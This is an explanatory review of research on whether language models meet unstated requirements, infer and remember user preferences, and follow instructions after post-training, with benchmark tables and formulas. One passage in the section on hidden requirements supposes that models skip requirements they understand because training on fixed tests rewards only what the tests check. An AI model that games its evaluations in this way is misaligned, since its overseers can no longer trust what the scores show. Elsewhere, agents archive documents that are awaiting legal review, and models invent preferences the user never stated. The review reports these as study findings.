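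Claude Opus improved by 13 points from version 4.5 to 4.6, then fell by 7 points in version 4.7, though the drop could be chance. Yet in Vasileva's test of explicit constraints, Opus 4.7 satisfied every constraint far more often than Opus 4.6 did, so in this case Opus improved on stated requirements without improving on unstated ones. Opus 4.7 averaged 4.5 steps per task, compared with 5.8 for Opus 4.6 with more reasoning, and its score fell most on accessibility and implicit reasoning. It may have explored less before acting.

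This leaderboard predates GPT-6 Astra and the other models released since mid-2026, so it can't show whether they are better at meeting unstated requirements.

### Why a 50 per cent pass rate does not mean failing half of everyday requests

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter deliberately chose hard tasks. One language model drafted each task and a second attempted it. The first then revised the task until the second failed or a limit on revisions was reached. After human review, the researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one met every criterion.

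Suppose, for illustration, that the researchers start with 1,000 everyday requests and discard the 900 that all the leading models handle correctly. If one of those models handles 45 of the remaining 100, it scores 45 per cent on the test, although it succeeded on 94.5 per cent of the original requests. The pass rates are therefore useful for comparing models but not for predicting how often one will disappoint its user.

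The selection may also have distorted the comparisons. The researchers list GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro among the models they used to decide which tasks to keep, but not GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Flash. This favours Pro over Flash, because a task that only Pro could pass would be kept, while one that only Flash could pass might be dropped. The researchers also revised tasks until a leading model failed, which has the opposite effect on whichever models they used for that step. The selection can't explain all the differences, because GPT-5.2-pro had the highest score in the study and isn't on the list either.

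The agents also couldn't ask the user anything. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter defend this choice on the grounds that many assistants work in the background, where users don't want to be interrupted. But asking is often the best response when an agent is about to delete a file that has no backup. *π-Bench* (2026) allows questions and records whether the agent inferred each hidden intention or the user had to supply it, so it can credit both inferring and asking.

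Using a language model to simulate the phone seems to be a smaller problem. The researchers report that the simulation was 98.6 per cent consistent, but that figure measures whether the same type of action changed the same settings. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93.3 per cent on the stricter measure, which required identical actions to produce identical results. The criteria mostly concern definite facts, such as whether the balance is between 0.45 and 0.55, so a biased judge would affect the results less than if it were rating quality.

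Sirdeshmukh and Wetter work for Labelbox, which has a commercial interest in the results. The company's *Bridging insight and innovation* promotes private benchmarks that reveal where models fail and guide the collection of data to improve them. A test that the best models fail about half the time is good publicity for that service. The scores may still be right, but an independent replication would make them more convincing.

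### When is it fair to test a hidden requirement?

A test of unstated requirements depends on how well its list of requirements matches what people expect. Two experts checked each draft for *Implicit Intelligence* to make sure that an agent could discover the requirement and that the requirement was not just the writer's own idea. The researchers acknowledge that their expectations may not match those of users from other cultures or age groups.

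Some of the results are debatable. In one task, the phone's language is Swahili, which its live captions do not support, and the agent must choose British English captions because the phone is set to Kenya. Agents missed such requirements in 88 per cent of the relevant tasks, but Sirdeshmukh and Wetter concede that this may test knowledge of iPhones more than understanding of the user. In the earbuds task, the user may have set the balance to 0.85 because of poor hearing in one ear, so a considerate agent would plan to restore it afterwards. GPT-5 did not plan to and still received full marks, although the researchers treat similar omissions in other tasks as failures.

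Software engineers face the same question when they test code. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, looked for flaws in programs that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. When a program lacked something that the prompt had never mentioned, they had to decide whether to blame the model or the prompt. They used the other models as a guide. For each unstated requirement $q$, they calculated

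$$\rho(q) = \frac{\text{number of models that usually omit } q}{\text{number of models that pass the official tests}}$$

If $\rho(q)$ is at most one half, most models meet the requirement without being told. Yao and colleagues conclude that a reader can infer it, so they count its omission as a failure. If $\rho(q)$ is above one half, they attribute the omission to the prompt. Omitting a requirement that the prompt states always counts as a failure, however many models miss it.

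This rule gives a sensible result in one of their examples. The models had to write a program that reports a website's recovery after a set number of successful checks. The reference solution resets its count of successes to zero before sending the report, but all seven programs examined reported the completed count of two. Either is reasonable, and the prompt didn't say which to do. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, had an underspecified prompt.

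The rule works less well when most models share a weakness. In one *Implicit Intelligence* task, the user asks the agent to archive old documents, some of which are marked as awaiting legal review. In 68 per cent of cases, agents archived documents without checking for this. If most models did so, the rule would attribute the failure to the request, although almost anyone who made that request would expect an agent to leave the documents awaiting review alone. The same would probably apply when agents failed to centre the balance for the earbuds. Yao and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that models may skip a requirement they understand, because training on fixed tests rewards only what the tests check, and that many models may misread a prompt in the same way.

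In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view, arguing that a benchmark may hide the particular cases it tests but not the requirements themselves. For example, if a specification calls for a program to read JSON files, a test may use any valid JSON file but may not require the program to read YAML, another format. If most models meet a requirement that the specification doesn't support, Yao and colleagues would count it, but Du and colleagues would not.

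The rule for which tasks to count can change a benchmark's results considerably. Du and colleagues audited CooperBench, which tests whether coding agents can add two related features to the same program, and excluded 183 of its 652 pairs of features. Some had hidden requirements, and others had ambiguous or contradictory specifications. With these pairs excluded, GPT-5.5's published success rate when working alone rose from 55.5 to 66.3 per cent. The exclusions also moved Du and colleagues' own system from half a point behind its strongest published rival to almost five points ahead.

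The stricter rule suits software specifications, which are supposed to be complete. It suits requests to a phone assistant much less well, because people normally leave things out of them, and a test without hidden requirements would not measure whether the assistant can fill the gaps. A fairer rule for such requests would count an unstated condition only if most people making the request would expect it to be met and the agent could discover the facts that make it relevant. The documents awaiting legal review meet both criteria, while the choice of British English may not meet the first. Applying this rule would require asking users what they expect, since neither other models nor two experts can establish that.

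The same disagreement affects safety tests. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 agent benchmarks and found that 61 per cent never state their security and safety requirements. One benchmark requires an agent to refuse to forge a passport, and another requires it to ask permission before sharing private information. The first requirement is uncontroversial, but people could dispute whether an agent should ask every time it shares something. The review also found that ideas of common sense differed between benchmarks. Huang and colleagues advise users to state which data an agent may open and which changes need approval, rather than rely on its common sense about security and safety.

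The answer most people would want can also be wrong for the person asking. *HEARSAYBENCH* contains 400 requests for help based on situations described in human rights reports. A refugee without papers might ask how to feed a family without mentioning their legal status, because it is part of their everyday life. Advice that suits most people with the same question might be useless to them, and the only clue in the request may be an oddly complicated plan for solving a simple problem.

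## Can models infer what a particular user prefers?

A model can learn from general text that notes to neighbours should be polite, but it can learn that a particular user dislikes exclamation marks only from what that user says, chooses or corrects. It can fail to infer this preference, forget it later in the conversation, or remember it but not apply it when writing the note. Larger models are most clearly better at remembering preferences. They are little better at applying them without a reminder, and the evidence on whether they are better at inferring them is mixed.

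### What two edits reveal

Suppose a model drafts notes for a user and puts an exclamation mark in each one. The user may dislike exclamation marks ($D$) or not mind them ($M$). Assume that one user in five dislikes them, that those users delete the mark 80 per cent of the time, and that the others delete it 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because they are rewriting the sentence anyway. If the user deletes the mark from two notes ($e_1$ and $e_2$), Bayes' rule gives the odds that they dislike it:

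$$\frac{P(D\mid e_1,e_2)}{P(M\mid e_1,e_2)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(M)}\cdot\frac{P(e_1\mid D)}{P(e_1\mid M)}\cdot\frac{P(e_2\mid D)}{P(e_2\mid M)} = \frac{0.2}{0.8}\cdot 8\cdot 8 = 16$$

The probability that the user dislikes the mark starts at 20 per cent, rises to 67 per cent after the user deletes it once and reaches 94 per cent after a second deletion. If the user then leaves the mark in a third note, the probability falls to 78 per cent.

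The calculation assumes that each edit is separate evidence. If both notes went to the same stern landlord, the user may dislike exclamation marks only in letters to him, and the second deletion adds little evidence to the first. A model that starts with too high a probability that its user is like most people will also need more edits to revise that estimate. The model could also ask the user, if the answer is worth the interruption.

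### Remembering a preference and using it

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow a preference that came up earlier in a conversation. In their benchmark, PrefEval, a user might say that they don't like jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans, where a standard answer would include jazz clubs. The researchers wrote 1,000 such pairs of preferences and questions on 20 topics, and put up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from real chats between the two parts of each pair. An LLM judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, counted a response as correct if it was helpful and respected the preference.

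The table shows the percentage of correct responses for three pairs of models from 2023 and 2024 when the user had stated the preference outright. "Reminder" means the prompt included an instruction to consider the user's earlier preference but did not repeat the preference. "Retrieval" means software found the five earlier exchanges most similar to the question and added them to the prompt, with an instruction to respect any preferences in them.

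| Model | No help, 10 exchanges | Reminder, 10 exchanges | Reminder, 70 exchanges | Retrieval, 70 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.4 | 89.6 | 46.2 | 73.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 15.2 | 93.4 | 80.0 | 70.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15.8 | 91.7 | 48.3 | 63.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 13.4 | 99.0 | 86.8 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7 | 84.5 | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.5 | 45.7 | – | – |

Without help, every model did badly after only ten exchanges, and the larger model did slightly worse in two of the three pairs. The reminder contained no information about the preference, yet it raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score from 13.4 to 99.0 per cent. Claude 3 Sonnet, like most of the other models, must therefore have been able to find the preference and follow it, but rarely did so without the reminder.

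Size made a much bigger difference in longer conversations. With a reminder, the larger Claude and Mistral models outscored the smaller ones by 7 and 4 points after ten exchanges, and by 39 and 34 points after seventy. When software found the relevant exchanges for them, the Claude gap shrank to 15 points and the Mistral gap disappeared. The larger models therefore seem to do better mostly because they are better at finding the preference in a long text. This is the best evidence that size reduces forgetting, although Anthropic has not published the sizes of its models and Claude 3 Sonnet was also the judge.

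The Llama pair doesn't fit the pattern. With a reminder, Llama 3 70B scored 39 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model could evidently follow the preferences, since it scored 84.6 per cent with retrieval after the same ten exchanges. The study does not establish why the reminder worked poorly for it.

On questions about restaurants, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, usually failed to apply a user's preference unless reminded, although it still had access to that preference. After 300 exchanges, or roughly 100,000 tokens, it scored 98 per cent with a reminder and 14 per cent without one.

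Zhao and colleagues also sorted the errors. Without help, models mostly recommended something unsuitable without mentioning the preference. With prompting, they more often stated the preference correctly and then recommended something that violated it. They also invented preferences the user had never expressed. A judge that looked only for a mention of the preference would have missed the contradictory recommendations and might have rewarded the invented preferences.

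The researchers then trained Mistral 7B on 80 per cent of the topics, using responses the same model had written with the reminder. On the remaining topics, it did better without a reminder than it had with retrieval. Training on conversations with ten intervening exchanges also improved its performance when there were seventy. The model, still the same size, had learned to do without a reminder what it could already do with one.

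### Preferences the user only implied

PrefEval also has versions in which the model has to infer the preference. In one, the assistant offers several options and the user accepts or rejects some of them. In another, the user reveals the preference in a single sentence of a conversation about something else.

These versions were harder for most models. The average scores below are for the ten topics about travel, entertainment, diet and health, with a reminder after ten exchanges.

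| Model | Preference stated | Preference implied by a choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87 | 61 | −27 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 92 | 71 | −21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87 | 77 | −10 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99 | 86 | −13 |

The larger models scored higher in both columns, but the larger Claude model's score dropped slightly more than the smaller one's when it had to infer the preference. On this evidence, greater size does not reliably reduce that drop. Some of the drop may be unavoidable, because a user who turns down a hotel could have several reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that a choice doesn't always reveal the preference behind it.

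*PersonaMem-v2* gives models much subtler clues about what users prefer. Its simulated users reveal their preferences while using the chatbot for other tasks. For example, someone might ask it to polish an email that mentions their eating habits. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested six OpenAI models and report in their summary that accuracy ranged from 37 to 48 per cent. GPT-5 mini and o4-mini, both small models that reason before answering, were among the best. Reasoning may therefore have mattered more than size, but the study has no comparison that varies size alone.

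Accuracy was lower when a preference contradicted the stereotype for that kind of person, when it had changed, or when the text came from somebody other than the user. The Bayesian example would predict the lower accuracy on preferences that contradict a stereotype if the model gives too much weight to its starting assumption about people in general.

The researchers then trained Qwen3 4B on 18,000 similar questions with reinforcement learning, and it reached 53 per cent, ahead of GPT-5. In a second version, the model read the history in chunks and kept only a short written memory:

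$$M_i = f_\theta(C_i,\, M_{i-1})$$

$C_i$ is the next chunk of conversation, $M_{i-1}$ is the memory so far and $f_\theta$ is the language model, which rewrites the memory without access to the user's later questions. The model answered from a final memory of 2,000 tokens instead of the full 32,000-token conversation and scored 55 per cent. Access to the whole conversation was therefore no advantage, which suggests that the remaining errors came less from forgetting than from failing to infer or apply preferences correctly. But GPT-5 generated the training and test questions in the same way, so the small model's lead may partly reflect training on that style of question.

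### Preferences that change

A remembered preference can also be out of date. An earlier benchmark, PersonaMem, includes a user who likes pizza, later discovers a gluten allergy and then asks for something to eat. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write more than 180 histories of this kind, each with 10, 20 or 60 chat sessions. The model being tested had to choose the best of four responses, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

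The best of the 15 models answered 52 per cent of the questions correctly with 20 sessions. The table shows the results by type of question and includes one pair of models from the same family.

| What the right response does | Average of 15 models | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls why a preference changed | 72 | 70 | 77 |
| Traces how a preference changed | 62 | 60 | 68 |
| Recalls a fact about the user | 46 | 55 | 41 |
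| Recognises the latest preference | 43 | 34 | 46 |
| Recommends something that suits it | 43 | 41 | 37 |
| Applies it to a new kind of situation | 36 | 33 | 32 |
| Suggests something the user hasn't tried | 18 | 10 | 24 |
| All questions | 43 | 39 | 45 |

GPT-4o was better than GPT-4o mini at keeping up with a changed preference, but no better at making a suitable recommendation or applying the preference in a new situation. This only partly agrees with PrefEval's finding that larger models remember preferences better without necessarily applying them more, because GPT-4o was worse at recalling simple facts. Gemini 2.0 Flash and its lighter version, Flash-Lite, differed by one point overall.

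Comparisons across model families give even less support to the idea that larger models infer preferences better. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 31 per cent, below GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the latest preference only 9 per cent of the time, far below chance, so it must have consistently favoured wrong options or failed to answer in the expected form. Either way, the score is a poor measure of how well it understood the user.

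The average also fell as the preference became more distant, from 74 per cent one session after the user mentioned it to 46 per cent after two sessions and 37 per cent after twenty. Much of the drop therefore came almost immediately, as in PrefEval. Retrieval improved the results of both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which confirms that part of their difficulty was finding the information. Comparing recall questions with application questions is less conclusive, because an option that repeats the reason for a change is easy to match with the text, while a good recommendation may share no words with it.

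### What map users did next

Conversations written by a language model may contain neater clues than real life. *MapSatisfyBench* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead used anonymised records from a Chinese map service. In one case, a driver asked for a charging station near a shopping centre. The reconstructed request also called for the station to be in a car park and, preferably, from a particular brand.

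The researchers reconstructed each unstated need from what the user did before and after the request. They kept a need only if the evidence for it existed before the agent had to respond, so the agent was not supposed to foresee the future. An agent's score for unstated needs is a weighted average:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $c_i$ measures how well the response meets need $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is larger if the user's history and current activity both support the need. A response that fully meets a need with weight 0.8 and half meets one with weight 0.4 scores 0.83.

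The table shows scores out of 100 over 500 requests, with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Stated needs | Unstated needs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 60.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 88.4 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 85.7 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8 | 67.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.5 | 71.7 |

The largest Qwen3 model met far more unstated needs than the two smaller ones. It also met many more stated needs, so part of its gain came from being a more competent map assistant. The 8-billion and 30-billion-parameter models did about equally well on unstated needs, possibly because the 30-billion one uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. Gemini Pro did worse than Flash on both measures.

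Agents seldom looked up the user's profile, so Bai and colleagues gave it to two reasoning models directly. The models' scores for unstated needs rose by only 2.6 and 3.7 per cent in relative terms, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rising from about 65 to 67. The main problem was evidently drawing the right conclusion from the evidence or acting on that conclusion, rather than lack of access to the evidence. However, the gain may understate the value of a profile, because the agents already had the user's activity from the same day and could ask a simulated user questions.

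Many of these needs depend on the time, place or task rather than on personal taste. For example, anyone who has just arrived by train without a car would want public transport. A person's next action also does not always reveal what they liked best, since they can choose only from what the app shows them. The researchers used GPT-5.3 to play the user and judge the responses, and also tested it as an agent. In a check on 68 cases, its scores for unstated needs were within 0.05 of human scores about 91 per cent of the time.

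### When there is nothing to infer from

A customer who asks for a website to search stocks and generate reports gives no clue about the colours or layout they want. A model can only find out by asking, and it may not ask. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models question simulated customers about 101 such websites. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.1 uncovered 13 per cent of the unstated requirements overall and less than 1 per cent of those about style. The best of the other prompting methods uncovered 17 per cent of the style requirements.

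The researchers' own system, OntoAgent, uncovered 55 per cent of them and 69 per cent of all requirements. It builds a checklist from descriptions of other websites, arranged under interaction, content and style. Before each question, it picks the most relevant item it hasn't covered, and it drops a branch if the customer isn't interested. Adding the checklist alone raised GPT-5.1's overall score from 13 to 41 per cent, and better ordering and pruning accounted for the rest of the gain.

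The model could evidently ask about style once something directed it to. But experts had chosen the checklist's three headings, and the test grouped its hidden requirements under the same three, so the checklist directed the model toward what the test scored. In a small trial, six participants rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for the best alternative, a much narrower lead than in the simulation.

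Jin and colleagues also ran OntoAgent with six other models, though they did not compare different sizes of one model. Each of the six uncovered between 55 and 68 per cent of the requirements, more than GPT-5.1 did with any of the other prompts.

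## Does post-training teach understanding or bring out what pretraining taught?

In PrefEval, a short reminder was often enough to make a model use a preference it had otherwise ignored. Instruction following in general may work similarly. A thousand training examples, or a good prompt, can make a base model respond much like an assistant, so it must have learned much of what it needs during pretraining. Following precise instructions takes more training, and some of the improvement comes from practice on similar instructions.

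### Three explanations and what they predict

Post-training might teach an ability that the base model lacks, which is how *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) describes instruction tuning. Post-training might instead only bring out an ability the base model already has. It might also teach surface cues, such as the usual form of an answer, that are enough to do well on tests.

| If post-training... | Larger models should... | More training examples should... | Changing the instruction should... |
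|---|---|---|---|
| teaches a new ability | learn more from the same examples | keep helping | change the response to match |
| brings out an existing ability | have more ability to bring out | soon stop helping, and a prompt might do instead | change the response to match |
| teaches surface cues | have no advantage once they know the cues | help only on similar tests | make little difference if the cues stay the same |

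Post-training may teach some abilities and bring out others that the model learned in pretraining. For example, a base model might already be able to write a polite note but have to learn to keep it to 80 words.

### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is true, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training.

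To test this, the researchers trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and they wrote 200 themselves. The prompts were varied, but the responses had a uniform style.

Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated its response as equal or better 43 per cent of the time against GPT-4 and 65 per cent against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is the most informative, because both models started from the same base model. LIMA did better, although Alpaca had learned from 52,000 examples.

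In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on up to 16 times as many examples did not make responses more helpful, as rated by ChatGPT, but using more varied prompts and better responses did. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data cut its failures in dialogue from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. So few conversations could hardly have taught the model to converse from nothing, which suggests that it drew on what it had learned in pretraining.

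But learning something quickly doesn't mean having known it already. Someone who knows many card games can learn a new one from a single explanation. The crowd workers also judged whole responses, so their judgments are weak evidence of whether LIMA could meet an exact word limit.

### A prompt in place of training

If the ability is already there, a prompt might bring it out without further training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first looked at how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had the post-trained version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests. For each token in its answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked which token it would have chosen.

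The base model ranked the post-trained model's token first in 77.7 per cent of cases and among its top three in 92.2 per cent. The largest differences were mostly in words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the differences became smaller later in the response.

These figures make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model was continuing text that the post-trained model had already started well. Even so, in a 200-token response the base model would have chosen differently about 45 times, and a few of those choices could change the whole answer. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to a weak chess program that agrees with a strong one on 95 per cent of moves. The hard part may be knowing which of the other moves to change, and how.

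Lin and colleagues then gave base models a prompt with general guidance and three examples written in the style of an assistant. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 5.

| Model | Base model, plain prompt | Base model, three styled examples | Developer's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.57 | 4.36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 |

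With the styled examples, all three base models scored higher than the versions their developers had post-trained. Vicuna, another post-trained version of Llama 2 7B, scored higher still, at 4.43. In 2022, however, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Prompting may have become more effective since then because of better pretraining, better prompts or both.

However, examples in a plain style raised Llama 2 7B's score only from 3.05 to 3.32. The improvement therefore came largely from the style of the examples, and GPT-4's scores may have reflected that style as well as helpfulness. Human comparisons agreed with the automatic ones 87.8 per cent of the time, but people may like the same style. The prompted models were weak at coding and mathematics, which the researchers accept may still need training.

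### Training without the instructions

Hewitt and colleagues removed the instructions from LIMA's training data and kept only the responses. A model trained this way might see a recipe for tiramisu but never a request for one. It can learn from this data what good responses look like, but not which response belongs to which request.

They also trained models on a single kind of task, such as writing poems from titles. An LLM judge then compared each one with a model given ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA's data, with a correction for length. The table shows each single-task model's win rate, where 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

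| Training | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Models trained on responses alone did almost as well as those trained on instructions and responses together. A model trained only on mathematics problems could explain how American states got their names, though it tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number, as in its training data. The exception was models trained on chess, which wrote chess moves whatever the request.

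The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. Some responses begin by restating the request, which could reveal the missing instruction, but OLMo's result hardly changed when they removed these restatements. The labels marking the user's and assistant's turns could also have given a hint, but Llama 2's win rate was still 41.8 per cent with the meaningless labels "A" and "B". Llama 2's pretraining data might have included instruction-tuning examples, but OLMo's developers had not deliberately included any in its pretraining data.

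Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether base models can match responses to instructions. For an instruction $i$, its own response $r$ and a response $r'$ to some other instruction, they tested whether

$$p(r \mid i) > p(r' \mid i)$$

The Llama 2 base model rarely produced a good response itself, but it matched responses with requests 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.4 per cent after instruction tuning. Topic alone is often enough to match a tiramisu recipe with a request for one, so the test does not show whether a base model can distinguish a note that keeps to a word limit from one that exceeds it.

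In their last experiment, the researchers did no training at all and adjusted the base model's probabilities with three rules:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $w$ is a possible next token and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The rules make the response more likely to end as it gets longer, discourage repetition, and raise or lower the scores of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. For example, a score of +4 multiplies a token's probability by about 55 relative to that of a token with a score of zero.

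The rules don't depend on what the instruction asks for, yet they raised Llama 2's win rate from 2.4 to 24.4 per cent. Any connection between the request and the response must have come from the base model. This is the strongest evidence that post-training brings out an existing ability, at least for answering ordinary requests. But 24.4 per cent is far below the 50 per cent that would indicate parity, and the researchers considered only one of their three printed examples a really good answer.

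### When more training data keeps helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured accuracy instead of preference and found that more data kept helping. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples for a given kind of task. The scores roughly followed the curve

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. For Llama 3 8B on IFEval, $a$ was 31.06 and $b$ was 11.9 when the training data came from Conifer, a dataset of instructions with many constraints. On that curve, the score rises from about 46 with 100 examples to 64 with 5,000. With Dolly, a dataset of more general requests, it rises only from about 38 to 46.

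More examples therefore helped mostly when they resembled the test. The model may have been learning to handle constraints in general, or just the particular constraints in IFEval.

Larger models gained more from the same data. In separate fits for Llama 3 trained on Conifer, the 70-billion-parameter model's lead over the 8-billion-parameter model grew from about 9 points with 100 examples to 15 with 5,000. This is hard to explain if models learn only simple cues, but it is consistent with post-training either teaching a new ability or bringing out an existing one.

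Raghavendra and colleagues also showed that an LLM judge can be misleading. They trained Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test, and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's responses 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics-trained model's only 0.24 per cent. The experiments on prompting and on missing instructions also relied on LLM judges, so their results may overstate how much a change of style achieves.

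An analysis of models' math errors suggests why the two sides disagree. About 100 training examples fixed most of the formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more examples. They conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Still, steady gains do not prove that an ability is new, because more examples could also make a model use an existing ability more reliably.

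### How much information does post-training add?

The disagreement arose partly because nobody had defined "superficial" precisely. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain through changes to its final layer alone. Such knowledge was enough for safety but not for mathematics or truthful answers.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to single out the final layer. They propose measuring how much information has to be added to a model for it to do a task well:

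$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of at least $\delta$ on task $T$ when it can use a model with parameters $\theta$. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, all in compressed form. If a very short program reaches that score, the model already contained most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs that worked, and the shortest one they found gives an upper limit.

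The base version of OLMo 3 7B could reach 68.5 per cent on IFEval, but only with a program of about 25 million bits (3 megabytes). The same model with random parameters never got above 26.6 per cent, so pretraining accounted for most of the score the base model could reach. After post-training, a program of about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) was enough for a high score, and longer programs brought almost no further gain.

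These results favour the view that post-training brings out what pretraining taught, but they do not rule out some teaching. Three megabytes is far less than the terabytes of text used in pretraining, but it is enough to hold several novels. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural cut-off for a "short" program. They also note that the models' post-training included training data for IFEval, so practice on its constraints may explain part of the effect.

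### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

None of this rules out reliance on surface cues. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested for it by changing the instructions. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and always answered "yes" or "no". The text that came with the two sentences varied:

| Type of instruction | Example |
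|---|---|
| Good | Can we infer the second sentence from the first? |
| Moderately misleading | Is the second sentence a paraphrase of the first? |
| Extremely misleading | Is this sports news? |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling fish flakes for stock |
| None | The two sentences alone |

The program always scored the answers as if the instruction had been a good one, so a model that obeyed a misleading instruction should have scored poorly.

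When the models were also given labelled examples, irrelevant instructions worked as well as good ones in every model, up to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For GPT-3 with 16 examples, misleading instructions made no practical difference either. Size alone had evidently not made models respond to what the instruction meant.

The examples weaken this evidence, though, because a person who saw 16 labelled pairs could work out the task and would sensibly ignore a remark about fish flakes. The results without examples are more informative. Without them, GPT-3 did barely better than guessing, so its results show little. The instruction-tuned model T0, with 3 billion parameters, did well, but equally well with good and misleading instructions. Only T0++, a version of the largest T0 model trained on more datasets, distinguished between all the types of instruction, and even it did suspiciously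 well with some of the bad ones.

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) changed the training instead. According to Hewitt and colleagues, the original training prompts contained a task description and an example, and performance fell less than expected when either was missing. Kung and Peng suggest that much of the benefit of instruction tuning may come from learning the format and the range of possible answers. But a description and an example carry much of the same information, so a model that understood both would also do almost as well with only one.

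### Do current models still ignore what instructions mean?

A model that ignored the meaning of its instructions could not have done as well as GPT-5 did on altered IFEval prompts, or as o3 did on *Inverse IFEval*, where the usual kind of response is wrong.

Models can also follow instructions when they shouldn't. *Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024) gave models a text and a list of candidate instructions, and asked which instruction matched the text. Many models carried out one of the instructions instead. The paper interprets this as a weak understanding of instructions. It is at least a different failure from the one in 2021, because these models acted on instructions they should only have compared with the text.

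However, models still rely on familiar material, since gains from training on one kind of constraint carry over poorly to other kinds. These gains may be real skills, but they are narrower than a general ability to follow instructions.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of instruction following in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B when instructions conflicted. It used a probe, a simple formula that tries to predict an outcome from the activations. One version gives each number a weight:

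$$\theta = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

$\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations for the two outcomes, and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary within each group. The probe multiplies a new prompt's activations by these weights and uses the sum to predict the outcome.

The probe scored up to 0.97 out of 1 at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. According to the paper, a high score is unsurprising because a model's internal state must differ when its behavior differs. The better comparison is with a prediction from surface features of the prompt. The probe beat that prediction by 17 points, so the activations contained information about the outcome beyond those features.

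This still does not show that the model understood the conflict. The probe could be detecting something that accompanies the choice without causing it. Researchers could test this by changing the activations along the direction the probe found and checking whether the model then followed the other instruction. That result would identify part of how the model chooses between instructions, but it would not show that the model knew what the user wanted.

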